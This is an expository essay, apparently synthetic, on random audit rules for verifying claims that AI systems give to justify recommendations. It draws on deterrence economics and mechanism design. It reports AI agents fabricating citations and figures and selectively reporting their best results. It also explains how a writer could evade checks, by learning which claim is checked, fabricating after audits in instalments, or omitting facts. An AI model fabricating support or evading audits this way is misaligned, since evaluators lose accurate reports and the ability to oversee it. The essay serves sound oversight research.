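# Spot-checking AI justifications: random audit rules for partially verifiable claims

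## What a justification claims and what a check can establish

AI systems that answer questions or recommend actions usually give reasons, often as factual claims with sources attached. To verify a claim, a reader has to find the relevant passage in the source and compare the two. This can take minutes or hours, so readers check few claims. Spot-checking means verifying a small part of a body of claims, usually chosen at random, and treating the whole according to the result. Tax authorities and financial auditors have long worked this way. For AI systems, it is an open question whether checking one randomly drawn claim is enough to deter the system from making claims up and, if not, how frequent the checks or how heavy the penalties must be.

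Suppose a clinic needs new blood-pressure monitors, and its purchasing manager asks an AI system which model to buy. The system recommends one and supports its choice with ten sourced claims, such as the device's error in a validation study, its failure rate after two years and the price of replacement cuffs. The manager has time to trace one of the ten. The AI system is the *writer*, the manager is the *evaluator* (a program could also fill that role), and the ten claims are the *justification*. A *fabricated claim* is one that the writer states as fact although it is false or the writer has no basis for it. A *check* establishes whether one claim is true and takes the evaluator time or money. The *audit rule* is the evaluator's full policy, which covers how often she checks, which claim she picks and what follows from each result.

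| Symbol | Meaning | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of claims in the justification | 10 |
| m | number of fabricated claims among them | the manager does not know |
| k | number of claims the evaluator checks when she audits a justification | 1 |
| q | audit rate: the probability that she checks any claim at all | 1 if she traces a claim every time |
| d | detection probability: the overall chance that she catches a justification with fabricated claims | q × m/10, if she draws the claim at random |
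| H | honest payoff: what an honest justification earns the writer | the reward for honest advice |
| g | gain: what one undetected fabrication adds | the extra reward that an invented failure rate brings |
| F | penalty: what the writer loses when caught, beyond forfeiting the reward for the justification | a deduction from its score |

If three of the ten claims are fabricated and the manager checks one claim in every recommendation, d is 0.3. If she audits only every second recommendation, d falls to 0.15. If only one claim is fabricated, she misses it nine times in ten even when she audits every recommendation, which is why a single check looks so weak at first.

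### Cheap talk, hard evidence and the case between them

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Stating an invented failure rate takes a writer no more effort than stating a true one. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows this with a firm, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in it, Rayco can believe what she says about her ability, because lying would get her the job she likes less. But if the demanding job pays so much better that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the claim carries no information. Rayco must then rely on its prior odds, and with the paper's numbers it always offers her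 the undemanding job. This hurts an able Sally too, because she cannot prove that she is telling the truth.

A writer that earns its reward whenever the evaluator accepts is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. AI systems need not be in that position, but some may be. For example, a system may have learned from a reward model (a program that scores answers in place of a person) that fabricated support scores well.

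*Hard evidence* is a statement that the speaker can show to be true. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a firm whose officers present an audited financial statement when offering new shares. An investor can rely on the audited figures without trusting the officers. But the officers still choose what else to show, and a wary investor will wonder about whatever they leave out.

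The clinic's case lies between the two. The manager can turn any one of the ten claims into hard evidence by tracing it, but the other nine will remain talk. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models this situation formally. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request whatever the facts are. The facts consist of several "aspects" that only the speaker knows, and the listener can find out at most one of them. In an example close to the clinic's case, a consultant who wants a project to go ahead regardless advises a decision maker who can verify only some of the consultant's facts. Talk regains some of its value here because the speaker has to settle on a story before learning which part the listener will test, so a speaker whose story is false in one place cannot be sure that the test will fall elsewhere.

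### What can be wrong with a sourced claim

A sourced claim asserts a fact and that a particular source supports it. The plainest failure is a false fact, such as a writer giving a monitor's failure rate as 1 percent when it is 4. A number without any basis is the same kind of failure. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue incidents from AI agents (systems that search, run code and write up results on their own) that their group built for the earth sciences. One agent reported that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast, although nothing in its data gave the distance. The figure was roughly right, but it still counts as a fabrication because the agent had no basis for it and a reader could not have told it apart from the numbers that did come from data.

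A true claim can also be cited to the wrong source. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) asked AI agents unsolved biomedical questions and audited the citations in their answers. One agent reported that an mRNA vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 stayed at about 91 percent, which is about right, but gave the identifier of an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine.

The writer can also mislead by selection. All ten claims about the monitor may be true and well sourced while the writer leaves out an eleventh, that the manufacturer recalled the device last year. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real case from machine-learning research, Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the practice in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little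 of the claimed improvement remained. Tracing one claim can reveal a false fact or a false source, but it cannot expose selection, because every claim the manager might draw would pass.

It is well documented that AI systems fabricate support, but how often they do so varies considerably with the system and with what one counts as fabrication. In one literature-review session catalogued by Kuznetsov and colleagues, the agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of published documents. Seven had never appeared in any search result the agent had seen, and some had formatting errors typical of text recalled from training. A reader who checked one of the 21 at random would have had a one-in-three chance of picking one of those seven. The catalogue illustrates types of failure, and Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring any rate from it.

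Estimates of how often models fabricate citations vary. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses were invented, across ten models on one benchmark and three on another. In Jeong's audit, only 0.7 percent of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real record. The newest models may do better still. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, researchers tested 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards on prompts that had exposed flaws in older models, and found that the new models almost never cite sources that do not exist. That analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Fabricated references are nonetheless becoming more common in published papers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*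 reports that a Columbia University team found them in one of every 277 papers that PubMed indexed in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains much of why the published record is getting worse even as new models improve.

Invented sources are the smaller part of the problem. In Jeong's audit, 15.9 percent of the citations that led to a real paper did not support the claim they were cited for. That figure is based on a language model's judgments. Using a judge from a different model family gave 10.6 percent, and no human experts have confirmed either figure. If these errors were independent, a justification with ten citations would have about an 82 percent chance of containing at least one at the higher rate, and 67 percent at the lower. The errors probably cluster, as the seven bad DOIs in one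 session suggest, in which case fewer justifications would contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

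A program can check whether the sources for all ten claims exist with very little effort, so spot-checking is largely unnecessary for that question. Kuznetsov and colleagues now have software compare every DOI with the documents the agent retrieved, and a link-checking tool in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* brought dead citation links below 1 percent when the models could use it competently. Whether the source supports the claim is harder to automate. A test that only looks for the reported number somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data. Their stricter program was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all claims. Annotators found most of the rest traceable, so a failure to verify a claim is poor evidence that it is false. A language model with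 the same evidence recognised more of the sound claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Simple automated tests can therefore catch the crudest fabrications across the whole justification, and spot-checks are better used for having somebody read the source.

Reading a justification more closely cannot replace a check. For more than two years, one of the earth-science systems swapped latitude and longitude when querying a biodiversity database, and returned species from the wrong part of the planet. When a deep-sea fish appeared in the results for an inland garden, the language model's output described it as a sign that the sea was near. Such answers repeatedly passed casual review until someone inspected the code. Many readers skip even a casual review. Tay, of the library of Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent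 copied reference entries into their papers without checking them.

### Deterring fabrication and deciding well

One can judge an audit rule by whether it deters fabrication or by whether it leads the evaluator to the right decision, and a rule can meet one standard while failing the other. A manager who rejects every recommendation unread deters fabrication completely, because the writer gains nothing by it, but she also turns down every good monitor. Suppose instead that she checks one claim in each recommendation, and that the writer supports good monitors with ten true claims and bad ones with ten invented ones. One check always exposes the bad ones, so she never buys the wrong device. But the writer has no reason to stop fabricating if all it loses when caught is an acceptance it would not have had anyway.

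Glazer and Rubinstein's model belongs to this second kind of world. Their listener cannot punish a false report (in the clinic case's notation, F is zero), so they expect every speaker to claim that the request is justified. They look for the rule that produces the fewest mistakes, counting both the unjustified requests the listener accepts and the justified ones she rejects. Their results therefore describe how well an evaluator can decide when she cannot deter false claims, not how much a penalty would change what the writer says.

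When a writer fabricates sparingly, one check is of little use to the decision itself. Suppose the manager believes that one justification in five contains exactly one fabrication among its ten claims. If she traces a random claim and it holds, the probability that the justification contains a fabrication falls only from 20 percent to about 18 (0.2 × 0.9, divided by 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8). The check is worth the afternoon it takes only if the prospect of it changed what the writer wrote.

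The two aims can also conflict. The vaccine answer in Jeong's audit gave the right efficacy but the wrong identifier. An evaluator who rejects a whole answer because of one bad source would have discarded sound information, which is a bad decision for that answer alone. She might still accept that loss for the sake of later answers if the same system will give her hundreds more.

### The order of moves

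Deterrence depends on the order of events. The evaluator first announces the audit rule. The writer, knowing the rule, then produces the justification, which fixes the ten claims. Only after the claims are fixed, a random draw determines whether the evaluator checks and which claim she traces. If she checks, she traces that claim and applies the consequence the rule attaches to the result. Glazer and Rubinstein's random mechanisms follow this order. The speaker reports on all the aspects, and the listener draws one at random, checks it, and accepts unless the check refutes the report.

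A penalty can affect what the writer writes only if the writer could have known about it. An AI system might learn the rule from its instructions or from its scores over many rounds of training. If the claim to be checked were drawn before the writing, and the writer could discover or guess which one it was, the writer could make that claim true and invent the other nine. Much the same happens if the writer may revise. If a manager asks about the failure rate and then accepts a corrected figure, the writer faces no penalty for fabricating the first one.

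The simplest draw gives each of the ten claims the same chance of being checked, regardless of its content. Such an audit is *report-independent*, meaning the writer can't make a claim less likely to be checked by changing the wording. The manager might prefer to check the claims that look doubtful, but then the wording does influence the draw.

She may also be tempted to depart from the rule once she has the justification, because the writer has already made its choice and tracing a claim will take her an afternoon without changing that choice. *Commitment* is her ability to bind herself in advance to follow the rule anyway.

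## How often to check for a given penalty

Assume that the manager can bind herself to her audit rule and that a check never gives the wrong answer. How often she must then check depends on what the writer stands to gain and lose. An honest justification earns it H, while one with a single fabricated claim earns H + g if the manager misses the fabrication and −F if she finds it. With detection probability d, fabricating is worth on average

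(1 − d)(H + g) − dF.

Fabrication does not pay if this comes to H or less. Gathering the terms in d turns the requirement into

H + g − d(H + g + F) ≤ H,

which rearranges to the *deterrence condition*

d ≥ g / (H + g + F).

If the manager catches the writer, the writer's payoff drops by H + g + F, from a reward of H + g to a loss of F. The detection probability therefore has to be at least the gain, g, divided by H + g + F.

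With one random check and a lone fabrication, d is q/n, and the condition becomes

q ≥ ng / (H + g + F).

Since q cannot exceed 1, some penalties are too small to work at any audit rate. The smallest penalty that works is (n − 1)g − H, and at that level she has to audit every justification.

### The clinic's numbers

Suppose an accepted recommendation is worth 1 to the writer, and the manager accepts an honest justification for a decent monitor 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that if the writer invents one claim, she always accepts unless she catches it. Then H is 0.6, g is 0.4, and with ten claims q must be at least 4/(1 + F). A writer recommending a poor monitor has more to gain from inventing a claim, because the manager would never accept an honest justification for it. For that writer H is 0 and g is 1, so q must be at least 10/(1 + F).

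| Penalty F (in accepted recommendations) | Audit rate needed, decent monitor | Audit rate needed, poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rate suffices | no rate suffices |
| 3 | every justification | no rate suffices |
| 7 | one in two | no rate suffices |
| 9 | two in five | every justification |
| 19 | one in five | one in two |
| 39 | one in ten | one in four |

These figures are calculated from assumed payoffs, not measured on any AI system. With one check per justification, a penalty worth two accepted recommendations deters none of the writers in the table, and a manager who wants to audit only one justification in five needs a penalty of 19 even in the milder case. Since she does not know in advance whether the monitor is good, she has to set the rule for the more tempted writer.

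She also has to guess g, and if she guesses too low, she will audit too few justifications. For example, if she believes that a fabrication adds 0.2 when it really adds 0.4, then at F = 3 she will audit about 53 percent of justifications when she needs to audit all of them.

### More than one fabrication

So far the writer has invented a single claim. One might worry that a rule strict enough for one fabrication would fail against a writer that invents five and collects five times the gain. If each fabrication adds the same g and the manager checks one claim, this does not happen. With m fabrications, she catches the writer with probability qm/n, so its expected payoff is

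(1 − qm/n)(H + mg) − (qm/n)F.

Subtracting H gives the advantage over honesty:

m × [g − (q/n)(H + F) − (q/n)gm].

The payoff is concave in m because its only squared term, −(q/n)gm², is negative. The bracket shrinks as m grows, so if it is zero or negative at m = 1, it is negative for every larger m. A rule that deters the first fabrication therefore deters all the others. Each further fabrication adds the same gain g and the same increase in the risk of being caught, but the writer has more to lose because the reward already includes the gains from earlier fabrications.

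| Fabrications m | Expected payoff at F = 1 | Expected payoff at F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The table assumes the decent monitor, one check in every justification, and a reward that rises with each fabrication without a cap. At F = 3, the writer neither gains nor loses from the first fabrication and loses from any more. At F = 1, the penalty is too weak to prevent fabrication but still limits it, because the writer does best to stop at three.

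If the reward does have a ceiling, later fabrications add less than the first, so the conclusion holds even more strongly. The difficult case is the opposite one, in which fabrications raise the writer's payoff only in combination. An invented failure rate may persuade nobody until an invented validation study and an invented user survey back it up. Suppose three such claims together raise the payoff by 0.4, while one or two alone add nothing. The writer must now include three false claims that could be drawn for checking, so the manager catches it with probability 3q/10. At F = 3 she needs to audit only one justification in three, whereas she would have to audit every justification to deter a lone fabrication with the same gain.

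An audit rate that deters a single fabrication may be too low to deter several at once. Suppose that one invented claim alone adds 0.04, three together add 0.4, and F is 1. If the manager audits a quarter of justifications, a single fabrication is just barely unprofitable, yielding 0.599 on average against 0.6 for honesty. Three together yield 0.85 on average, and she would have to audit two-thirds of justifications to deter them. She therefore has to apply the condition to each number of fabrications. For every m from 1 to n, qm/n must be at least G/(H + G + F), where G is the total gain from m fabrications.

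### More than one check

When the manager traces k different claims instead of one, she misses all m fabrications only if every claim she draws comes from the n − m sound ones. Counting the possible draws gives

d = q × [1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a single fabrication the bracket reduces to k/n. Two checks in every justification therefore do the work of one check at double the rate, and they bring the smallest workable penalty for the decent monitor down from 3 to 1. With three fabrications among ten claims, a second check raises the detection probability from 30 to 53 percent, and a third raises it to 71.

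A simpler bound is often good enough. The first draw misses with probability 1 − m/n. If the earlier draws all missed, each later draw is slightly more likely to hit because fewer sound claims remain, so the chance that all k draws miss is at most (1 − m/n)^k. This bound depends on the share of false claims, not on the length of the justification. If a tenth of the claims are false, 29 checks catch the writer at least 95 percent of the time, whether there are a hundred claims or ten thousand.

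How the manager spreads her checks affects how well they deter fabrication. Suppose she can make ten checks for every ten justifications. She can trace one claim in each, or pick one justification at random and trace all ten of its claims. Both plans detect a single fabrication with probability 0.1. If the writer invents every claim, one check per justification always catches it, while the full audit catches it only one time in ten. At F = 3, and with no ceiling on the reward, a writer facing the rare full audits would earn 3.84 on average by inventing all ten claims, compared with 0.6 for honesty. Deterring the first fabrication guarantees deterring the rest if she checks one claim per justification or fully audits every justification, but not if she checks many claims in only a few justifications.

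*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the sampling formula with measurements, though on records of neural-network training and not on written claims. A scientist divides a training run into segments of 50 steps and commits to a record of the network's state at the start and end of each. A verifier picks ten segments at random, reruns them from their recorded starting states and compares the results with the record. To simulate fraud, the researchers stopped some runs early and filled the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of the record with copied material.

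| Share of the run fabricated | Bound on the share that passes ten checks | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The ranges cover three kinds of network, and each figure is based on 45 fabricated runs. The 49 percent comes from an image classifier, where 22 of the 45 runs passed. About nine of its 83 segments were false, and the exact formula gives a pass rate of 30 percent for that number. Nguyen and colleagues traced each pass and found that in 21 of the 22 the draw had missed every fabricated segment. That is more misses than 45 independent draws would usually produce, but they were bad luck rather than a failure of the checks themselves. In the remaining run, the verifier drew a partly fabricated segment, but the tolerance for rounding differences let it through.

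The rerun was also the only method that worked against these forgeries. Statistical detectors that looked at the submitted record without recomputing anything did little better than guessing. At best, they rated a random fabricated run as more suspicious than a random honest one 56 percent of the time. Even with the rerun, ten checks catch a scientist who tampers with a single segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time, depending on how many segments the run has.

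Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula fails if the scientist can watch the draws as they happen. Once all ten have appeared, the scientist can safely fabricate the rest of the run. Similarly, if an AI system delivered a long report in instalments to a manager known to trace exactly one claim, it could safely fabricate the remaining instalments once she had traced it. One remedy they suggest is to give every segment its own independent chance of a check, so that earlier draws can't be used to predict later ones. Their experiment involved no penalties and no forgers who adapt, so it supports the formula for d but doesn't show whether a given d deters anyone.

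### The economics of crime and tax evasion

The deterrence condition is a special case of a much older calculation. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. With income Y from the offence, a conviction probability p and a punishment worth f in money, the expected utility is

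pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

If Y is H + g, f is H + g + F, p is d, and utility is simply the payoff, Becker's formula for an offender's expected utility gives the writer's expected payoff from fabricating. In Becker's approach, offenders differ from others in their costs and benefits, and they need only offend less when the expected cost rises. They don't have to be unusual people or calculate quickly.

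Becker wanted to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving p and doubling f leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on policing. This leads to the uncomfortable result that the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. For the decent monitor, the manager could audit one justification in a hundred and set the penalty at 399.

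Becker did not think that equal expected penalties deter real offenders equally. Judges had long held that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, and data on seven felonies across American states seemed to support this view. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. If they disliked it, rare, heavy punishment would deter more than frequent, light punishment with the same expected penalty. Whether equal expected penalties deter an AI system equally is a separate empirical question.

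Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's calculation to training language models. They say a model has an incentive to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Their condition is slightly stricter than the one above, with H + F in place of H + g + F, because they assume the model keeps the extra gain even when the auditor catches it. For the decent monitor at F = 3, the required detection probability rises from 10 to about 11 percent.

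Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to declare and pays tax at rate t on that amount. With probability p the authority audits the return, learns the true income and charges a higher rate z on whatever the taxpayer left out. Hiding a little income pays if pz is less than t. With a 30 percent tax and a 60 percent penalty rate, the authority has to audit half of all returns to prevent taxpayers from hiding income.

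In this model, a tax audit uncovers everything, so hiding more doesn't raise the chance of discovery, but it does raise the fine. When the manager traces one claim, the fine is fixed, but each additional fabrication raises the chance of discovery. In both cases, the expected penalty grows with the amount of deception. Under the plan of rare full audits with a flat penalty, neither the fine nor the chance of discovery grew with the number of fabrications, and the plan failed against the writer that invented everything. A high enough penalty for each fabricated claim would fix it.

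### When the chance of detection depends on the lie

The chance that a random check exposes a false claim depends on the truth as well as on what the writer says. The same ten sentences about a monitor can contain one false claim or five, depending on what is true of the monitor, and a random check is five times as likely to find a false claim if there are five. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) gives a general model of this. An agent whose true situation is u can report any v. Its chance of escaping detection may depend on both u and v. If caught, it loses its payment and owes a fine that may also depend on both. In one example, a machine misstates its speed to get a job, and the operator inspects it once, at a random moment around the time the job should finish. The chance of exposing the machine rises in proportion to the gap between the true and reported finishing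 times, until it reaches one half.

In this model the agent keeps any benefit from the decision itself, because verification happens after the decision takes effect. The clinic's case would be similar if the manager bought the monitor first, traced a claim later and could not take back the writer's reward. The writer would then lose only F, and the condition would tighten to d ≥ g/F. Even if the manager audited every justification, she would need a penalty of 4 for the decent monitor, compared with 3 when she checked before buying.

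Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if every possible lie carries some risk of detection, large enough payments make truth-telling worthwhile under any decision rule, even without fines. This is because the reward for honest work, H, and the penalty, F, enter the denominator of the deterrence condition in the same way, so an extra unit of either deters equally, provided that g stays the same. But neither payments nor fines can deter a lie that carries no risk of detection, such as when the writer reports ten true claims and leaves out the product recall.

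Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, distinguish two reasons why a lie may escape detection. The evaluator may use an unreliable instrument, whose chance of catching a lie depends on how far the report is from the truth. Or she may have a perfect instrument but use it on only some reports. She can then base the choice of whom to check on the report, but not on the truth, which she does not yet know. The manager's random check combines the two. Tracing a claim shows whether that claim is true, but it is an unreliable test of the whole justification, and it works better the more the writer has invented.

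Ferraioli and Ventre also ask for a stronger kind of deterrence, in which an agent prefers honesty even if it compares the worst outcome of telling the truth with the best outcome of lying. This is meant to make the rule work on agents that reason poorly about what might happen. The detection probability must be at least the range of possible rewards divided by the fine. If the writer's reward lies between 0 and 1, checking one claim in every ten-claim justification requires a penalty of 10, compared with 3 under the ordinary condition. Halving the audit rate raises these penalties to 20 and 7. The larger figures are safer when the manager cannot observe how the writer judges its own odds. However, Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that anyone could enforce the very large fines that would allow very few checks.

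All of these models take detection probabilities as given. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) starts instead from the tests that produce them. The principal hears a message and then chooses a test, and the agent's chance of passing depends on their true type. The paper works out when each type has one test that best screens out all other types. Where that holds, the principal loses nothing by always using that test for agents who claim that type, and a simple set of probabilities can represent the whole collection of tests.

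### A test with language models

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) combines a version of the deterrence condition with an experiment on language models. In its model, an agent gains V for getting a non-compliant proposal approved, loses L if an audit exposes it, and earns nothing for an honest report. If both reports take the same effort to write, misreporting gains the agent nothing on average when the detection probability is at least V/(V + L). This is the condition from the beginning of the section with H = 0, g = V and F = L.

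The full inequality also includes the effort of writing each report. The payoffs given just before it imply that p(V + L) must be at least V plus the effort of the honest report minus the effort of the misreport, but the printed inequality swaps the two effort terms. The error matters outside the paper's experiment, because inventing a failure rate takes less work than finding one. The saved effort adds to the writer's gain from misreporting, which raises the detection probability needed. With V = 1 and L = 2, an honest report that takes 0.2 more effort than a false one raises the threshold from 33 to 40 percent, whereas the printed version would lower it to 27 percent.

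In the experiment, two copies of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, play a Trader and a Risk Manager. The Trader proposes a financial position and attaches a short text and four checkable claims about its intent, its confidence and whether two risk measures stay within agreed limits. The Risk Manager audits with probability q, checking one to four of the claims against the true state. About half of the proposals fall just within the limits. Each configuration ran for 200 episodes with each of five random seeds.

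Bańka and Chudziak varied the incentives while holding q at 0.3. A false claim therefore has at most a 0.3 chance of being detected, even if audits catch every false claim they check.

| Setting | V | L | Detection needed (costs equal) | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

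A Trader that followed the incentives would misreport in the first two settings and stay honest in the third, but hardly any bad proposals got through in any of them. The share was 0.6 percent when the Risk Manager verified only one claim per audit, against 1.0 percent when it verified all four. Bańka and Chudziak take this as evidence that the prospect of a random spot-check keeps the Trader honest throughout the report. But a single check at q = 0.3 catches one false claim among four only 7.5 percent of the time, far below all three thresholds, so a Trader that was calculating should not have been deterred.

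A simpler explanation is that the Trader had little tendency to get bad proposals approved. In the baseline setting, the share of bad approvals stayed below 1 percent even without audits. Bańka and Chudziak write that an unaudited Trader deceives more under high temptation, but they report high-temptation results only at q = 0.3.

The audit failure rate, about 20 percent in the baseline, does not measure lying alone. An audit also fails when a checked claim violates a limit, so a Trader that openly reported a breach could fail one too. The reported failure rate for single checks, 0.00, is also hard to explain. Audits of all four claims failed 26 percent of the time, and a failed audit contains at least one bad claim out of four. A single random check should therefore have failed at least 6.5 percent of the time, or about 20 times in the roughly 300 audits. Bańka and Chudziak attribute the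 0.00 rate to the smaller number of claims checked, but sampling alone cannot account for it.

The experiment gives better evidence that checkable claims help an honest agent. Without them, the Risk Manager approved at most about 9 percent of the compliant but borderline proposals. With them, it approved more than 96 percent, whether or not it audited. The experiment did not compare checkable claims with ordinary free-text explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than the possibility of checking it. Audits only added costs, which lowered the two agents' combined payoff on borderline proposals from 1.64 without audits to 1.54 when the Risk Manager audited every proposal.

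Testing the deterrence condition requires a model that often misreports when nobody checks. The experimenter would then raise the detection probability from below the threshold to above it. If the model responds to incentives as the theory assumes, fabrication should become rare at a detection probability near one third when V = 1 and L = 2.

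## Checking one claim when rejection is the only sanction

The deterrence condition relies on a penalty, which an evaluator may not have. The clinic's manager can turn a recommendation down, but she probably can't fine an AI system or influence its training. For a writer recommending a poor monitor, H and F are then both 0, and the required detection probability becomes g/g, or 1. Unless detection is certain, the lie is worth trying, so the manager should expect every poor monitor to be described as good. Glazer and Rubinstein work out how she should respond.

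Most of their results concern two facts. Suppose a monitor's value to the clinic depends only on its accuracy and its durability. The writer knows both, but the manager knows only how likely each combination is and has time to test just one. The writer describes both to the manager, who then follows a rule. For each description, the rule sets how likely she is to test accuracy, test durability or decide without a test, and which results lead her to accept. The writer knows the rule and picks the description with the best chance of acceptance. The best rule gives the lowest total probability of buying a poor monitor or turning down a good one. If one kind of mistake is worse for her, she can give it more weight, and the results below about the form of the best rule still hold.

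### Three probabilities that sum to at least one

Suppose a monitor is worth buying only if it is both accurate and durable. Of three monitors, one is accurate and durable, one is accurate but fragile, and one is durable but inaccurate. Under any rule, the probabilities of rejecting the good monitor, accepting the fragile one, and accepting the inaccurate one sum to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle*, and the three monitors form an L on a grid of accuracy against durability, with the good one at the corner.

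To prove it, take the description that works best for the good monitor, and suppose the writer uses it for all three. The manager's rule may leave something to chance, but however the chance falls, one of four things happens to the good monitor:

- She rejects it, with or without a test, which is a mistake.
- She tests accuracy and accepts. The fragile monitor is just as accurate, so it would have passed too.
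- She tests durability and accepts. The inaccurate monitor is just as durable, so it would have passed too.
- She accepts without a test, in which case both poor monitors would have got through.

Every outcome involves a mistake about at least one of the three monitors, so the three probabilities sum to at least 1. The writer may have a better description for a poor monitor, but that can only raise the sum.

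The manager can choose which mistakes she makes. If she always tests accuracy, she always buys the fragile monitor. If she tosses a coin to choose the test, she buys each poor monitor half the time. If she rejects everything, she fails to buy the good one. In all three cases, the probabilities of a mistake on each monitor add up to 1.

The same reasoning applies to a justification with ten claims. Suppose a recommendation deserves acceptance only if all ten are true, and consider ten poor monitors, each with a different claim false. Whenever the manager accepts the fully true justification, she has checked at most one claim, so she would also have accepted at least nine of the ten poor monitors. If she always accepts the fully true justification, the acceptance probabilities of the poor monitors must therefore sum to at least nine. If she checks one claim at random, she accepts each poor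 monitor nine times in ten. These probabilities sum to exactly nine, so no other way of choosing the claim or interpreting the result can lower the average.

### A fair coin is enough

There is one such inequality for every L on the grid. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the manager can find her best rule by minimising the total probability of a mistake subject to these inequalities alone, which is a linear programme that a computer can solve easily. Noga Alon proved that such a programme always has a solution in which every mistake probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, so the best rule never needs a finer source of chance than a fair coin.

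If the writer admits that the monitor is poor, the manager rejects it. If the writer claims that it is good, she tosses a coin. Each side of the coin carries one of three instructions: "reject", "check aspect 1" or "check aspect 2". Both sides may carry the same instruction, and the instructions may differ from one claim to another. After a check, she accepts the monitor if the value matches the writer's claim and rejects it otherwise.

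| The coin's two sides | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| reject, reject | rejects this claim without a check |
| check 1, check 1 | always checks aspect 1 |
| check 1, check 2 | checks one of the two at random |
| reject, check 1 | rejects half the time and otherwise checks aspect 1 |

The last row looks odd because it means turning down a truthful writer half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein had expected that a best rule would never need to do this, but Alon's proof did not rule it out, and they then found a problem in which every best rule does it to at least one justified request. They use the name *fair random mechanism* for the rule that tosses the "check 1, check 2" coin whenever a writer claims to be justified.

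### When the check should be random

In one of their examples, a lawyer argues that the judge should release his client because two witnesses contradict each other. The judge has time to investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness could have given any of I accounts, with all I² combinations equally likely. The lawyer's request is justified if the accounts differ, so there are I unjustified cases, one for each account that both witnesses could give.

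Under the fair random mechanism, a lawyer whose witnesses agree describes one of them truthfully and invents a different account for the other. He succeeds half the time, so the judge makes I/2 mistakes on average across the I² combinations. A judge who does not randomize does worse. Her best rule is to release the suspect if the lawyer can point to a witness who gave any account other than, say, the first one on a list. She then makes I − 1 mistakes, one for each of the other accounts that both witnesses could give.

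The L-principle shows why no predictable rule does better. Suppose the judge correctly refuses release when both witnesses gave account 1 and also when both gave account 2. She must then refuse it when one gave account 1 and the other account 2, although that request is justified. So if she correctly refuses release in one case of agreement, each of the other I − 1 cases of agreement leads to at least one mistake, because she either wrongly grants release in that case or wrongly refuses a justified request. With ten possible accounts, she makes nine mistakes in a hundred combinations with the best predictable rule and five with the coin.

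The opposite happens if the sum of the two facts is what matters. Suppose accuracy and durability are scores between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and a monitor is worth buying if its scores sum to at least 1. Half of all monitors are poor, and each poor monitor passes half the time under the fair random mechanism, so the manager is wrong with probability 1/4. She would be wrong equally often if she ignored the writer, tested accuracy and accepted any score of at least 1/2.

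She does better if she asks the writer to point to one score above 2/3 and tests that score. Her mistakes now fall into three groups. She rejects good monitors with both scores below 2/3, and she accepts poor monitors with either accuracy or durability above 2/3. Each group is a triangle on the grid with an area of 1/18, so the probability of a mistake is 3/18, or 1/6. For a general threshold z between 1/2 and 1, the probability is

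(1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2,

which is smallest at z = 2/3. Random checks can't improve on this either. Glazer and Rubinstein divide part of the square into non-overlapping L's, and the L-principle then requires mistakes with a total probability of at least 1/6.

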